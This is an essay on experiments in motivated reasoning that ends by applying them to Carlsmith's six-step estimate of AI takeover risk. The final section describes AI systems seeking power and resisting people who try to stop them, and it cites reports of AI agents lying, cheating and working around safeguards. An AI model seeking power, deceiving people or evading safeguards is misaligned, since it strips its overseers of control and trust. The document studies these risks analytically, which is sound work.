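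### A message that tells a Bayesian nothing

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2022) used a design in which prior beliefs should make no difference. Earlier experiments had given people partly informative news on topics such as their own intelligence, and compared their reactions to good and bad results. Some found that people reacted more to good news, while others found no difference. People also tended to react too little to any news, which made a small bias hard to detect. Thaler avoided this problem by using messages that should not have changed a Bayesian's trust.

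One question gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, just before Obama took office, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants had to give a figure that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of their beliefs. A participant who guessed 50 might then see the message "The answer is greater than your previous guess of 50." The message came either from True News, which is always right, or from Fake News, which is always wrong, and the participant had to estimate the probability that it came from True News.

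True News sends "greater than" if the answer is above 50, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below 50. She considers each case 50% likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message should not change her trust. The same is true of "less than". Her guess already reflects her views on crime, however extreme they are.

This argument depends on comparing the answer with her median. Suppose the message had compared it with 40 instead, and she thought the answer was 80% likely to be higher. The likelihood ratio for "greater than" would then be 0.8/0.2, or 4. If she had considered both sources equally likely, her trust should have risen to 80% even if she had no wish about the answer.

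Thaler assumed that Republicans would like the murder rate to have risen under Obama and that Democrats would like it to have fallen. If Republicans trust a "greater than" message more than a "less than" message, and Democrats do the opposite, their prior beliefs cannot explain the difference.

Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018. Of the 1,300 people who completed it, 987 passed attention and comprehension checks. The main analysis covers 897 of these, of whom 627 preferred the Democrats and 270 the Republicans. Participants answered nine political questions, on subjects including racial discrimination, climate science, gun laws and crime by refugees. They also answered one question about their own score and three neutral questions, including one about the latitude of the centre of the United States. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a $10 bonus.

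| Comparison | Average difference in trust |
|---|---|
| Message favouring own party, compared with one favouring the other party | 9.1 points |
| Message favouring own party, compared with a neutral one | 3.7 points |
| Message favouring the other party, compared with a neutral one | −4.8 points |
| Fake News, compared with True News, on political questions | 6.0 points |

The 9.1-point gap is moderate but very unlikely to be due to chance. Thaler found a significant gap on eight of the nine political questions. The gap also grew with partisanship. Thaler's estimates imply a gap of about 4 points for someone who barely preferred one party and about 14 for someone who rated one party at 0 and the other at 100. A replication a year later confirmed the main results.

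Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News on political questions, although they could not tell which was which. The murder rate in 2016 was 53, so someone who guessed 70 would hear from True News that the answer was lower and from Fake News that it was higher. If they guessed 70 partly because they wished the rate were high, the same wish would make the false message more attractive. Participants did not trust Fake News more on the neutral questions, where they presumably had no such wish.

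### Could something else explain the gap?

Participants' ratings of the messages may have expressed loyalty to their party rather than what they believed. To test this, Thaler asked half of them to guess again after seeing the message. They were more likely to follow the message if it favoured their own party. Thaler argues that people who only wanted to express loyalty would already have done so in their first guess, so they would have had no reason to go further in their second.

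A harder problem is that the design depends on the first guess being a true median. Suppose a Republican guesses 50 but, on reflection, thinks it 54.5% likely that the answer is higher. If he considers both sources equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a trust of 54.5% for "greater than" and 45.5% for "less than", a gap of 9 points without any motive. Small errors in the first guesses could therefore produce the whole effect if people in both parties consistently made guesses that were slightly less partisan than their beliefs.

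Thaler considers whether people think harder when they see the question a second time, and so move towards their real, more partisan belief. Participants spent almost the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages, 14.6 and 14.8 seconds on average. This suggests that they did not think longer about either kind, but both kinds could still have made them reconsider. Thaler also argues that if people had moved their first guesses towards the average guess, a similar pattern should have appeared on the neutral questions, and it did not. But people have less reason to moderate a guess about latitude than one about race or crime. The experiment gives much stronger evidence of a motive than the two standard designs do, but it does not rule out this explanation.

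The results are also compatible with coherence-based reasoning. A message that favours a party fits well with liking that party, so people who like the party would find the message more believable. The experiment counts against the view that people just apply Bayes' rule to different prior beliefs, but it does not show which psychological process they use instead.

In a later study, people expected others to have this bias and took advantage of it. Thaler (2023), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, again found the bias with a version of the same design. Other participants then chose which message a recipient would see, and some could earn more if the recipient rated the message as truthful. Those with this incentive were 14.5 points more likely to choose the false message when it favoured the recipient's party than when the true message did. Participants without the incentive did not show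 this tendency.

### Good news about other people

Kunda's definition of a motive covered any wish about a conclusion. If every wish had this effect, people should also trust good news about the world more than bad news. Thaler (2022) tested this prediction in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, using the same design in two experiments with more than 1,500 participants. One question asked what percentage of children with a severe form of leukaemia survive for at least five years. Others concerned infant mortality, global poverty and deaths in armed conflicts.

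| Type of message | Average difference in trust |
|---|---|
| Good news about the world, compared with bad news | −0.2 points |
| Favours own party, compared with the other party | 5.3 points |
| Better news about own performance, compared with worse | 8.5 points |

The standard error for good news was 0.7 points, so the experiments can rule out an effect even a third as large as the one for politics. Optimists and pessimists do not seem to have cancelled each other out, because people whose first guesses were optimistic were no more likely than others to trust good news. In surveys of another 470 people, most expected good news to make people happier, but about as many expected a bias towards bad news as towards good news.

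Thaler concludes that a belief has to do more than make people feel better to trigger motivated reasoning. It may also have to support their self-image or political identity, help them persuade others, or affect how they behave. This is some evidence on what the triggers are, which Hutmacher and colleagues list as an open question. However, the questions were about strangers, so the experiments did not test much stronger wishes, such as those of a parent whose child has leukaemia.

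The evidence on whether financial stakes bias beliefs is mixed. Thaler cites a 2020 study by Barron as a sign that they may not be enough to do so, but Qiao found that small payments shifted estimates slightly.

### Learning which side to argue

Most news, unlike Thaler's messages, does not tell people whether the truth is above or below their own guess. Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with realistic arguments. They used the fact that log-odds add up, so a Bayesian should reach the same conclusion whatever order the evidence arrives in.

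In Little and Nunnari's first study, participants read about real American ballot propositions that had supporters and opponents in both parties. They saw examples of politically aligned supporters and opponents either before or after reading reasons for or against the proposition. If party loyalty biased how people read the reasons, an endorsement from their own party should have had more influence when it came before the reasons. Little and Nunnari found no sign of this.

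In the second study, researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposition, and others afterwards. Among those who learned their side afterwards, people who had to argue for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than people who had to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Prior beliefs cannot easily explain the increase, because both the side and the order were assigned at random.

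Little and Nunnari also asked people how they themselves would vote. Those answers are better evidence of what people believe than answers given while playing the green taxi company's lawyer. Simon and Read cite other experiments in which people came to believe the side they had to argue, even when they could earn up to €100 for an unbiased judgment.

Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may matter more than party loyalty. Their first study seems to conflict with Thaler's results, but its propositions had support from both parties, whereas Thaler chose questions on which the parties disagreed. Participants also expected their own party to support propositions they already liked, so some may have had a directional goal before they saw any endorsement. If so, changing the order would have made little difference.

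### A formula without a plausibility constraint

Thaler represents a wish by adding one term to Bayes' rule:

log-odds after = log-odds before + evidence + motive term

The evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The motive term is the difference in how attractive the two conclusions are, multiplied by the person's susceptibility to motivated reasoning. If susceptibility is 0, the formula is Bayes' rule. Otherwise, the person reasons as though they had received extra evidence for the conclusion they want.

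The news experiment was designed to make the evidence term 0, so any difference in trust between the two messages should come from the motive term. Average trust was 57%. A 9.1-point gap centred on this average is about 0.37 in log-odds, or a motive term of roughly 0.19 in favour of one message and 0.19 against the other.

A stronger wish might have a motive term of 0.5. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. How much this changes the probability depends on the person's starting probability.

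| Estimate without the wish | Odds without the wish | Odds with the wish | Estimate with the wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1.65 to 1 | 62% |
| 4.8% | 1 to 20 | 1.65 to 20 | 7.6% |

The wish raises the first estimate by 12 percentage points and the second, which is lower, by fewer than 3. The relative increase is larger for the second estimate, at 60% compared with 24% for the first.

Strong evidence can still outweigh a wish. If evidence reduces the log-odds from 0 to −7, the probability falls from 50% to 0.09%, and a motive term of 0.5 raises it only to 0.15%. Thaler notes that people with opposite motives would therefore move closer together if they received precise enough information. But the wish adds the same 0.5 to the log-odds whether the evidence is strong, weak or ambiguous, so the formula alone contains no plausibility constraint.

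Suppose a gambler wants a coin he knows is fair to land heads, and a tennis fan wants her favourite player to win an evenly balanced match. Both should start at 50%. If their wishes are equally strong, with a motive term of 0.5, the formula moves both to 62%. The fan could justify this by pointing to the player's serve or recent form, but the gambler has no comparable argument about the coin, so Kunda's theory instead predicts that he will stay close to 50%.

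Other models do include such a limit. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, describes a tension between the conclusions people wish to reach and those that are plausible, and proposes a way to combine the two. Thaler's formula could also include a limit if its motive term shrank as the evidence left less room for interpretation, but the news experiments do not show how much it should shrink.

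## Patterns that signal a shock: how ambiguity loosens the constraint

An experimenter who wants to test whether a wish has less effect when the evidence is clearer has to vary the clarity of the evidence and keep the wish the same. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues did this in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), which reports five experiments with 1,714 people. Participants had to identify patterns on a screen, some of which meant that something unpleasant might be about to happen.

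### Stripes, dots and electric shocks

In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam had one wrist connected to a device that gave mild electric shocks. The experimenters adjusted the current until each participant rated the pain between 7 and 9 out of 10. A patch of slanted stripes then appeared for 0.15 seconds, and participants said whether it leaned left or right. In some rounds a left-leaning patch meant danger, and in others a right-leaning one did. If the dangerous pattern had appeared, there was a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds. Participants' answers had no effect on the shocks, but correct answers improved their chances of winning a prize.

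A participant who convinces herself that she saw the safe pattern can wait more calmly. If people do this, they should make more mistakes about dangerous patterns than about safe ones. Participants got 31.4% of the dangerous patterns wrong, compared with 27.7% of the safe ones. The gap was 2.4 percentage points for the easiest patterns, 2.5 for the medium ones and about 8 for the hardest, which were almost vertical. Only the last gap was statistically significant.

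The next three experiments took place online and used losses of money instead of shocks. In one, participants judged the same striped patches. In another, they saw eight patches in a row and judged which way the patches tended to lean. In the last, they saw 100 dots and judged whether more were blue or red. The figures in the table come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the raw averages.

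| Threat and task | Participants | Extra errors on threatening patterns | Increase for each step in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, one striped patch | 60 | 4.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Loss, one striped patch | 221 | 16.5 points | 9.2 points |
| Loss, eight striped patches | 426 | 4.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Loss, coloured dots | 407 | 8.5 points | 1.2 points |

The steps in difficulty differed between tasks, so the figures in the last column cannot be compared. But the bias grew with difficulty in all four experiments, and chance is unlikely to explain any of these increases. Across all four, participants got 30.2% of threatening patterns wrong and 21.9% of the others.

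Prior beliefs cannot explain this difference, because the same pattern meant danger in some rounds and safety in others. Distraction by fear is probably not the explanation either, because it should have done the most harm on easy patterns, where people could be surest that they were in danger, but the bias was smallest there. The bias also does not seem to come from participants thinking that their answers could prevent a loss. The 81% who correctly said afterwards that their answers made no difference were about as biased as the rest (8.3 points compared with 9.7).

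The results fit the plausibility constraint, but they would also fit a wish of constant strength, as in Thaler's formula. Suppose a wish always adds 0.5 to the log-odds that a pattern is safe. A participant who would otherwise be 80% sure that she saw the dangerous pattern drops to 71% and still gives the right answer. If she would otherwise be 55% sure, she drops to 43% and gives the wrong one. Participants are close to 50% more often on hard patterns, so the same wish causes more errors there. To show that ambiguity gives a wish more influence, researchers would have to find more errors on hard patterns than a wish of constant strength would cause.

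The task also differs from the reasoning Kunda described, in which a student thinking about her prospects can build a case from her memories. Someone who has seen a patch of stripes for 0.15 seconds has almost no material for such a case. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception in these tasks may be close to automatic.

### Does a stronger wish produce a larger bias?

Before looking at the results, it helps to know what an economist might expect. Engelmann and colleagues began with a model in which people choose their beliefs by weighing comfort against cost. In simplified form, it gives:

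bias = 2 × strength of the wish / (accuracy bonus + 2 × difficulty of self-deception)

The strength of the wish depends on how likely and how unpleasant the shock is, and on how much the person dreads it. Self-deception is harder when the pattern is clearer. The model therefore predicts that a clearer pattern or a higher bonus will reduce the bias, and that a worse threat will increase it.

The results supported only the prediction about clarity. In the second experiment, participants stood to lose either 10p or £5. Their average anxiety was 3.39 out of 5 with the smaller loss and 4.15 with the larger one, but the bias was only about 2.7 points larger, which could easily be due to chance. Raising the bonus for accuracy from 10p to £8 left the bias at about 17 points.

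Engelmann and colleagues therefore proposed another model, in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the evidence, but cannot go beyond it. This limit is close to Kunda's plausibility constraint, and the model resembles the simplest version of Kunda's theory, in which the strength of a wish does not matter. In a question of probability, the limit is set by the defensible range, which is the span of estimates that a person could justify to a fair-minded listener from the evidence at hand. On this model, even a mild wish could move someone's estimate to the favourable end of that range, and a stronger wish could move it no further.

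The evidence for this is limited, because a loss of £5 is trivial compared with losing a career or a reputation. A person with that much at stake might also look for new arguments to widen the range, which participants could not do with a patch of stripes.

### Losses but not gains

The fifth experiment compared losses with gains. One group of 300 people started with £16 and lost 50p whenever the loss pattern appeared. Another 300 started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the gain pattern appeared. After 32 rounds, people in both groups could expect to have £8, so only the description of the money differed.

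People who faced losses were about 14 points less accurate on the loss pattern than on the safe one. People who hoped for gains were about 5 points less accurate on the gain pattern, which suggests slight pessimism, because equally wishful thinking would have made them more accurate on it.

The pessimism may have been insurance. A participant who says she saw no gain pattern has a chance of an accuracy bonus if she turns out to have gained nothing. In line with this, the reversal was small and not significant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking. But the bonus was £1 for one randomly chosen round, so a correct answer was worth only about 3p on average. This seems too little to make many people insure themselves, although they may not have done the calculation.

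Engelmann and colleagues think anxiety is the more important difference. The group facing losses reported more anxiety (3.32 out of 5, compared with 2.88) and less excitement. In two of the earlier experiments, more anxious participants also tended to be more biased, though the relationship was weak. If the result holds outside the laboratory, a researcher who fears losing a grant may be more biased than one who hopes to win a grant of the same size.

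The lack of an effect for gains may depend on the task. In *Belief updating*, Barron (2021) also found no bias when only money was at stake, but Qiao's participants showed a slight bias even though they could only gain.

### Can a wish to be accurate make bias worse?

Kunda suspected that an accuracy goal would often strengthen a directional bias. People who expect a mistake to have serious consequences will think harder, and may therefore find more reasons to believe what they want. Many psychologists assumed that an accuracy goal would weaken the bias. In 1990, Kunda noted that nobody had seriously tried to settle the question by pitting the two goals against each other in one study.

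Some evidence suggests that careful thought and bias can occur together. In a 1976 experiment by Berscheid and colleagues, participants watched a recorded discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to their expected date and remembered more about that person, but they also liked that person better than the others. Neuberg and Fiske (1987) found something similar when participants expected their reward to depend on a partner's performance. Paying attention did not remove the bias in either experiment, but the results do not show that it made the bias worse.

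Engelmann and colleagues varied both goals. In the first four experiments, they sometimes offered participants a small bonus for accuracy and sometimes a large one, worth up to 200 times as much. With the large bonus, participants took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder. In the three experiments with striped patches, the larger bonus did not make them noticeably more accurate or less biased. They could not look at the patches again during the extra time they spent thinking.

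The dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so participants could count them. About 9% said they always counted, 38% sometimes and 53% never. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias. Those who never counted were right 73% of the time, and a larger bonus did not reduce their bias. Among those who sometimes counted, the larger bonus reduced the bias significantly.

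This fits Kunda's view that an accuracy goal helps only when people have a better strategy to turn to. The evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the experimenters did not assign people to count. People who count dots may differ from others in other ways, and the bonus did not significantly reduce the bias across all participants in the experiment.

The results do not support the idea that accuracy goals make bias worse. Across the four experiments, the estimated effect of a larger bonus ranged from reducing the bias by 1.4 points to increasing it by 0.1. Given the uncertainty in these estimates, the true effect could be an increase of two or three points at most. But the experiments do not test Kunda's idea where it is most plausible. People who work harder at counting dots get better evidence, but more effort spent evaluating an unwelcome study may only give them more objections to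 it.

Other studies of incentives have had mixed results. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2019) found that positive feedback had a lasting effect on people's beliefs, while the effect of negative feedback faded. People also recalled the two kinds of feedback differently. Rewarding people for accurate beliefs reduced the bias. Here too, effort may improve the evidence, since people who try harder may remember feedback they would otherwise have overlooked. But Engelmann and colleagues cite a study by Simmons and Massey in which rewards of up to $50 did not correct football fans' excessive optimism about their team. Fans who want to predict a match accurately have no way to check their answer comparable to counting the dots.

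### Vague traits and uncertain prices

Most people rate themselves above average on many good qualities. In 1989, Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg found that this tendency is stronger for vague traits than for precise ones. Sensitivity, for example, can mean noticing other people's feelings or being easily moved by music. A woman who notices feelings but dislikes music can decide the first meaning is more important, and a man with the opposite qualities can choose the second. Both can then call themselves more sensitive than average and be right by their own definitions. When the researchers gave participants specific definitions, the tendency weakened.

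Ambiguity clearly makes a flattering answer easier to defend here, because it lets people choose which question they answer. It is less clear that they choose out of a wish to flatter themselves. People know their own qualities best, so a man may think of music first when he hears "sensitive" simply because music is important in his life. In that case, the specific definitions would have reduced the bias by removing this difference in interpretation, without affecting any motive.

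In Guy Mayraz's *Wishful Thinking* (2011), 145 Oxford students looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price. They were randomly assigned to be farmers, who earned more if the price was high, or bakers, who earned more if it was low. Both groups also earned a bonus for accuracy. Farmers predicted higher prices than bakers, although students who wanted to use the bonus as insurance against an unfavorable price would have leaned the other way. The difference was larger for charts on which students were less confident on average.

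Students who were generally confident in their predictions were more biased than those who were not, which suggests that the bias didn't come from students who thought prediction was impossible and just wrote down the price they hoped for. This is compatible with the result about uncertain charts. A chart can leave plenty of room for different predictions, and a confident person may be more likely to see a favourable one as obvious.

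Raising the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 did not reduce the difference between farmers and bakers. According to the best-known model in which people weigh the comfort of a belief against what they lose by being wrong, the bias should have fallen to a fifth of its size, and Mayraz rejected that prediction statistically. But Engelmann and colleagues report that a later study by Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez failed to replicate the basic result and found pessimism instead. The wheat experiment is therefore weaker support for the effect of ambiguity than the experiments with threatening patterns.

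### When ambiguity made the bias disappear

In 2025, Hu and Papadokonstantaki found the opposite of what these studies would suggest. In Qiao's summary, they gave people feedback relevant to their self-image. They told some people exactly how accurate the feedback was, told others only the probabilities of different levels of accuracy, and gave a third group ambiguous information about its accuracy. People's reactions to good and bad news differed most when they knew the accuracy, and did not differ when the accuracy was ambiguous.

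"Ambiguity" means different things in these experiments. Engelmann and colleagues made it hard to tell which pattern had appeared. In Hu and Papadokonstantaki's study, people could see whether the feedback was good or bad but did not know how far to trust it, so they may have given all of it little weight.

Suppose that someone gives bad news half the weight of good news. If she knows feedback is right 75% of the time, its likelihood ratio is 3, so good news raises her log-odds by 1.10 and bad news lowers them by 0.55, a difference of 0.55. If she does not know the accuracy and treats the feedback as right only 55% of the time, good news raises her log-odds by 0.20 and bad news lowers them by 0.10. The difference is only 0.10, which an experiment could easily miss, even though she still discounts bad news by half.

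The motives also differed, since participants who saw threatening patterns wanted to avoid a loss or a shock, while those who received feedback wanted to think well of themselves. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because people can also use loosely presented feedback to protect their self-image. In *Protecting the Ego*, Castagnetti and Schmacker (2020) let people choose what kind of feedback they would get about their rank on an intelligence test. People tended to choose feedback that made bad news less noticeable, and they then changed their beliefs less in response to it. They did not react this way when the feedback was about a random number.

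Together, these results suggest that people's wishes influence their conclusions more when they are unsure what the evidence means than when they are unsure whether to trust it. No experiment has tested this directly by varying both kinds of uncertainty. Ambiguity may also have a weaker effect in some settings than in the pattern tasks, as Qiao's inconclusive result on closely fitting models suggests.

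### Ambiguous evidence and thin evidence

Evidence is ambiguous if a reasonable person could read it as supporting different conclusions, and thin if there is too little of it to easily justify any conclusion. The two should affect motivated reasoning differently, though people often describe both as having little to go on. According to Kunda's theory, ambiguous evidence helps a person justify what she wants to believe, while thin evidence gives her little to build a justification from.

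An experiment by Klein and Kunda (1989) shows how people can use ambiguity. Participants expected to play a history quiz either with a man as their partner or against him, and saw him get a perfect score on some sample questions. Those who expected him to be their partner judged him to be better at history than those who expected to play against him. The future opponents still rated him above average, since they could not deny his score. But they thought luck played a larger part in the quiz and the average student would do better at it, both of which made his score less impressive. The score was clear, but how much ability it showed depended on these beliefs, which participants could adjust.

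Omoto and Borgida (1988) gave people much less useful information. White men learned about a White woman whom they expected either to date or to meet only briefly. They were told mostly about her preferences, such as her favourite foods and colours, which are a poor basis for arguing that someone will be good company. In similar studies, people who expected to date someone had liked that person more. Here, the men who expected a date paid more attention to the information but did not rate the woman as any more likeable. Kunda concluded that a wish affects an impression only when people have enough material to justify it.

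One null result is not strong evidence. The men may have been less motivated to like their date than participants in the other studies were, or the study may have missed a small effect. The studies being compared also differed in more than the amount of information. A better experiment would give people the same motive and randomly vary whether they received a few uninformative facts, many mixed facts or clear facts. Kunda's theory predicts the largest bias in the group with mixed facts.

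Some experiments on games of chance seem to contradict this prediction. In a 1951 study by Marks, children drew cards from packs, knowing what proportion had pictures. They were more likely to predict a picture when it would win them a point than when it would lose them one. A known proportion leaves very little ambiguity, so the plausibility constraint should have prevented the bias.

Kunda answered that the wish may have affected how the children interpreted the probability, without changing the probability itself. A person can agree that an event has a 60% chance and still call it "slightly likely" or "quite likely", depending on what she hopes for. Arrowood and Ross found this kind of difference in 1966. On a six-point scale, people who had prepared hard for a test rated their chance of having to take it higher than other participants did, but the percentages they gave for people in their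 situation were no higher. People who discuss a risk only in words may therefore show a bias that would not appear in their numerical estimates.

Motivated reasoning is also possible when a question has little direct evidence but plenty of ambiguous indirect evidence. A couple thinking of opening the first restaurant on an island have no previous restaurants there to learn from. But they can compare the island with a nearby town, count the ferry passengers or ask the owner of the local shop, and these may point to different conclusions. If they want to open the restaurant, they can rely on whichever is most encouraging. The risk of an AI catastrophe is similar, since nobody has observed one but people can draw on many arguments and analogies.

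### How much unwelcome evidence can people explain away?

The plausibility constraint implies that people will eventually change their minds as unwelcome evidence accumulates. Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson looked for the point at which this happens in a 2010 study of a simulated election campaign. Participants who learned a little bad news about a candidate they supported liked the candidate more, but their opinion began to fall as they learned more. Redlawsk and colleagues called the turning point an affective tipping point and thought that growing anxiety helped cause it. However, anxiety was associated with more bias in the experiments on threatening patterns, so it does not always make people more realistic.

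Excuses should become harder to believe as they accumulate, because each new one lowers the chance that all of them are true. Suppose that a supporter has a separate excuse for each scandal, and that each excuse independently has a 70% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 17% for five scandals and 3% for ten. She could accept each excuse when she first heard it and still find the whole set unbelievable. But if she decides that a hostile newspaper invented every story, she needs only one excuse, and its plausibility does not fall in this way. A single explanation for all the unwelcome evidence can therefore delay the tipping point for a long time.

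### Knowingly believing without evidence

Kunda's theory assumes that people want their beliefs to rest on evidence and would give up a belief if they noticed that it did not. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found an exception. They asked 347 people about claims such as "God exists" and "people have free will". In one version, participants imagined presenting all their evidence to a perfectly open-minded and rational listener, and estimated the probability that listener would assign to the claim. The listener's judgment is almost exactly the standard Kunda thought people set for themselves.

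Participants also said whether they believed each claim, and whether believing it would make them better people or make their lives easier. They believed 90% of the claims they thought the evidence favoured, but usually only 17% of those they thought it did not. Among the fifth of claims that they considered most morally valuable to believe, the latter figure was 43%. They also tended to feel justified in these beliefs, with an average rating of 4.9 out of 7.

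Practical benefits had no such effect once the researchers accounted for moral value. People did not knowingly believe things to make life easier or to be liked. They may still need the illusion of objectivity in these cases, because they do not regard convenience as a good reason for a belief.

The 43% figure includes claims for which participants thought the evidence was evenly balanced, so not all of these participants believed something against the evidence. They may also have been wrong about why they held their beliefs. Cusimano and Lombrozo ran an experiment with 1,070 people to check whether people can recognise a moral bias while it is affecting them. Each read about one of two real studies of restaurant tipping in Houston. The studies used similar methods, but one found that White customers left larger tips than other customers, and the other found no difference.

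Some participants read only about a study's methods and aims, while others also learned its results. People who did not know the results rated the quality of the study that found a racial difference at 3.84 out of 7 on average, while those who knew them rated it at 3.49. Ratings of the other study hardly changed. Prior beliefs probably don't explain the lower rating, because people in a separate survey tended to guess that Black customers tipped less.

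Participants then rated how much their judgment of the study had depended on their views about whether it is disrespectful to use race to form beliefs about people's tipping. Those who had read about the racial difference reported more influence (4.24 out of 7) than those who had read only about the study's methods and aims (3.59). Across all groups, 74% thought this influence had been about right. Those who had read about the racial difference did not report a similar increase for their views about using a person's sex, which had no bearing on the results. This suggests that they were not just claiming any influence that sounded admirable.

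These findings limit the illusion of objectivity, but people still need a justification for their beliefs. A person who thinks a belief is respectful or helps her behave well has a reason to hold it, though not a reason to think it true. Such a reason could also affect judgments of danger. Someone who thinks a false reassurance would do more harm than a false alarm may demand more evidence before calling something safe. That can be a sensible rule for choosing precautions, but it will bias her estimate of how likely the danger is. Pointing out the bias may not persuade her to correct it, because she may already know about it and approve.

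## A six-step estimate of AI catastrophe: how far defensible choices can move it

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count and no agreed base rate. Nobody has watched a giant asteroid hit the Earth either, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this comparison in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* to show that AI risk estimates lack similar data. Small AI accidents cannot provide it. According to titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend in deaths from AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology and not the future systems that worry people.

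Indirect evidence is plentiful. People can draw on theories about how intelligent agents behave, on analogies with earlier inventions or with the effect of humans on other species, and on a growing number of test results. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, mentions thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to complete their tasks. People can take these incidents as a sign that AI is hard to control, or as early warnings that give developers time to fix the problem. This ambiguity allows people's wishes to influence their conclusions.

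### Six steps to a catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the danger into steps to estimate the chance that humans will permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070. The worry is that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to seek power and to resist people who tried to stop it.

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain by having power over people. In the last step, an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

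The table shows Carlsmith's probability for each step, followed by the probabilities that result from halving or doubling the odds.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Odds halved | Odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 48% | 79% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 67% | 89% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 25% | 57% |
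| 4. Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 48% | 79% |
| 5. They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 25% | 57% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 97% |
| All six steps | 5.1% | 0.9% | 17.6% |

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The 40% for step five, for example, is the chance of disempowerment if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the six figures therefore gives the probability that all six steps happen, which is 5.1%.

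In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the steps. Doubling the odds at steps three and five alone would raise the estimate to 10.5%.

### Doubling or halving the odds at every step

Doubling the odds adds 0.69 to the log-odds, as much as the student in the first section gained by deciding that her practice test had covered the wrong chapters. A change of that size is easy to justify at any one step. On step three, someone could defend either 57% or 25% using points that Carlsmith makes. The case for 57% is that developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they can measure, without directly controlling or understanding the goals that result. The case for 25% is that tests will reveal many problems before release, and that companies will fear liability and public anger.

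A person who doubles the odds at every step reaches 17.6%, while one who halves them reaches 0.9%. These estimates differ by a factor of 20, although no single step looks unreasonable. Doubling and halving the odds of Carlsmith's final estimate instead gives 9.8% and 2.6%, which differ by a factor of less than 4. Splitting a question into steps makes the reasoning easier to check, but it also lets a person's wishes affect the answer at six points. The readers who felt threatened by research on caffeine similarly lowered their rating of each part of the method a little.

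Some steps leave more leeway than others. Doubling the odds turns a probability p into 2p/(1+p), and halving them turns it into p/(2−p). The ratio between the two results is:

leeway = 2(2−p)/(1+p)

This is 2.29 for a step at 40%, 1.64 at 65%, 1.33 at 80% and 1.08 at 95%. Multiplying the values for all six steps gives the factor of 20. Steps three and five together account for a factor of 5.2, while step six contributes almost nothing because it is already close to certain.

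The factor of two is only an illustration. If each step moved by 0.19 in log-odds instead, roughly the motive term in Thaler's experiment on political news, the range would be 3.3% to 7.6%. The calculation also assumes that a person pushes every step in the same direction. If each push went up or down at random, many of the pushes would cancel, and the product would fall between about 2% and 8% roughly 70% of the time.

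A person's choices could all move the estimate in the same direction because of a wish or because of an honest general belief. For example, someone who thinks governments respond badly to new dangers has a reason to raise the estimates for both steps four and five. The calculation therefore gives the furthest the plausibility constraint would let someone move the final estimate, if a doubling is the most they could justify at each step. It does not measure anyone's actual bias, and a person who arrives at 1% or 17% may not be biased.

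### When evidence settles a step

Carlsmith made his 65% forecast for step one in 2021, and the evidence has changed a great deal since then. Alexander (2026) notes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Sceptics could still argue that current systems lack one of the three properties, but developers have until 2070 to add it. So suppose step one is now 99% likely.

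| | Odds halved at the other steps | Carlsmith's figures at the other steps | Odds doubled at the other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step one at 99% | 1.8% | 7.8% | 22% |

The range shrinks from a factor of 20 to a factor of 12. The new evidence removes the leeway of 1.64 at step one but does not change the leeway at the other steps, since we can know that such systems are feasible without knowing how hard they are to control.

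The evidence also limits how far a person can move the estimate. Someone who reached 0.9% by halving every step can now get only as low as 1.8% that way. To return to 0.9%, they would have to cut another step further, for example by lowering step five from 25% to 12%. They might find a new argument for the cut and sincerely believe that it had persuaded them. A listener would be more likely to notice the shift if the person had written down their earlier answer for each step.

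Step two has also become clearer. Cotra says that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human in the loop, and that the answers are now known. With step two also at 99%, the range is 2.7% to 25%, a factor of 9. Almost all the remaining leeway is in steps three, four and five.

Evidence about those steps is harder to interpret because one incident can affect several of them in opposite directions. If an AI agent works around a safeguard, that suggests safe systems are hard to build, which raises the probability of step three. But such warnings could also prompt a response before the damage becomes very large, which is partly why Carlsmith gives step four a 35% chance of being false. People can therefore stress whichever effect supports the estimate they want, much as the analyst could choose between two models of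 why a country withdraws its troops.

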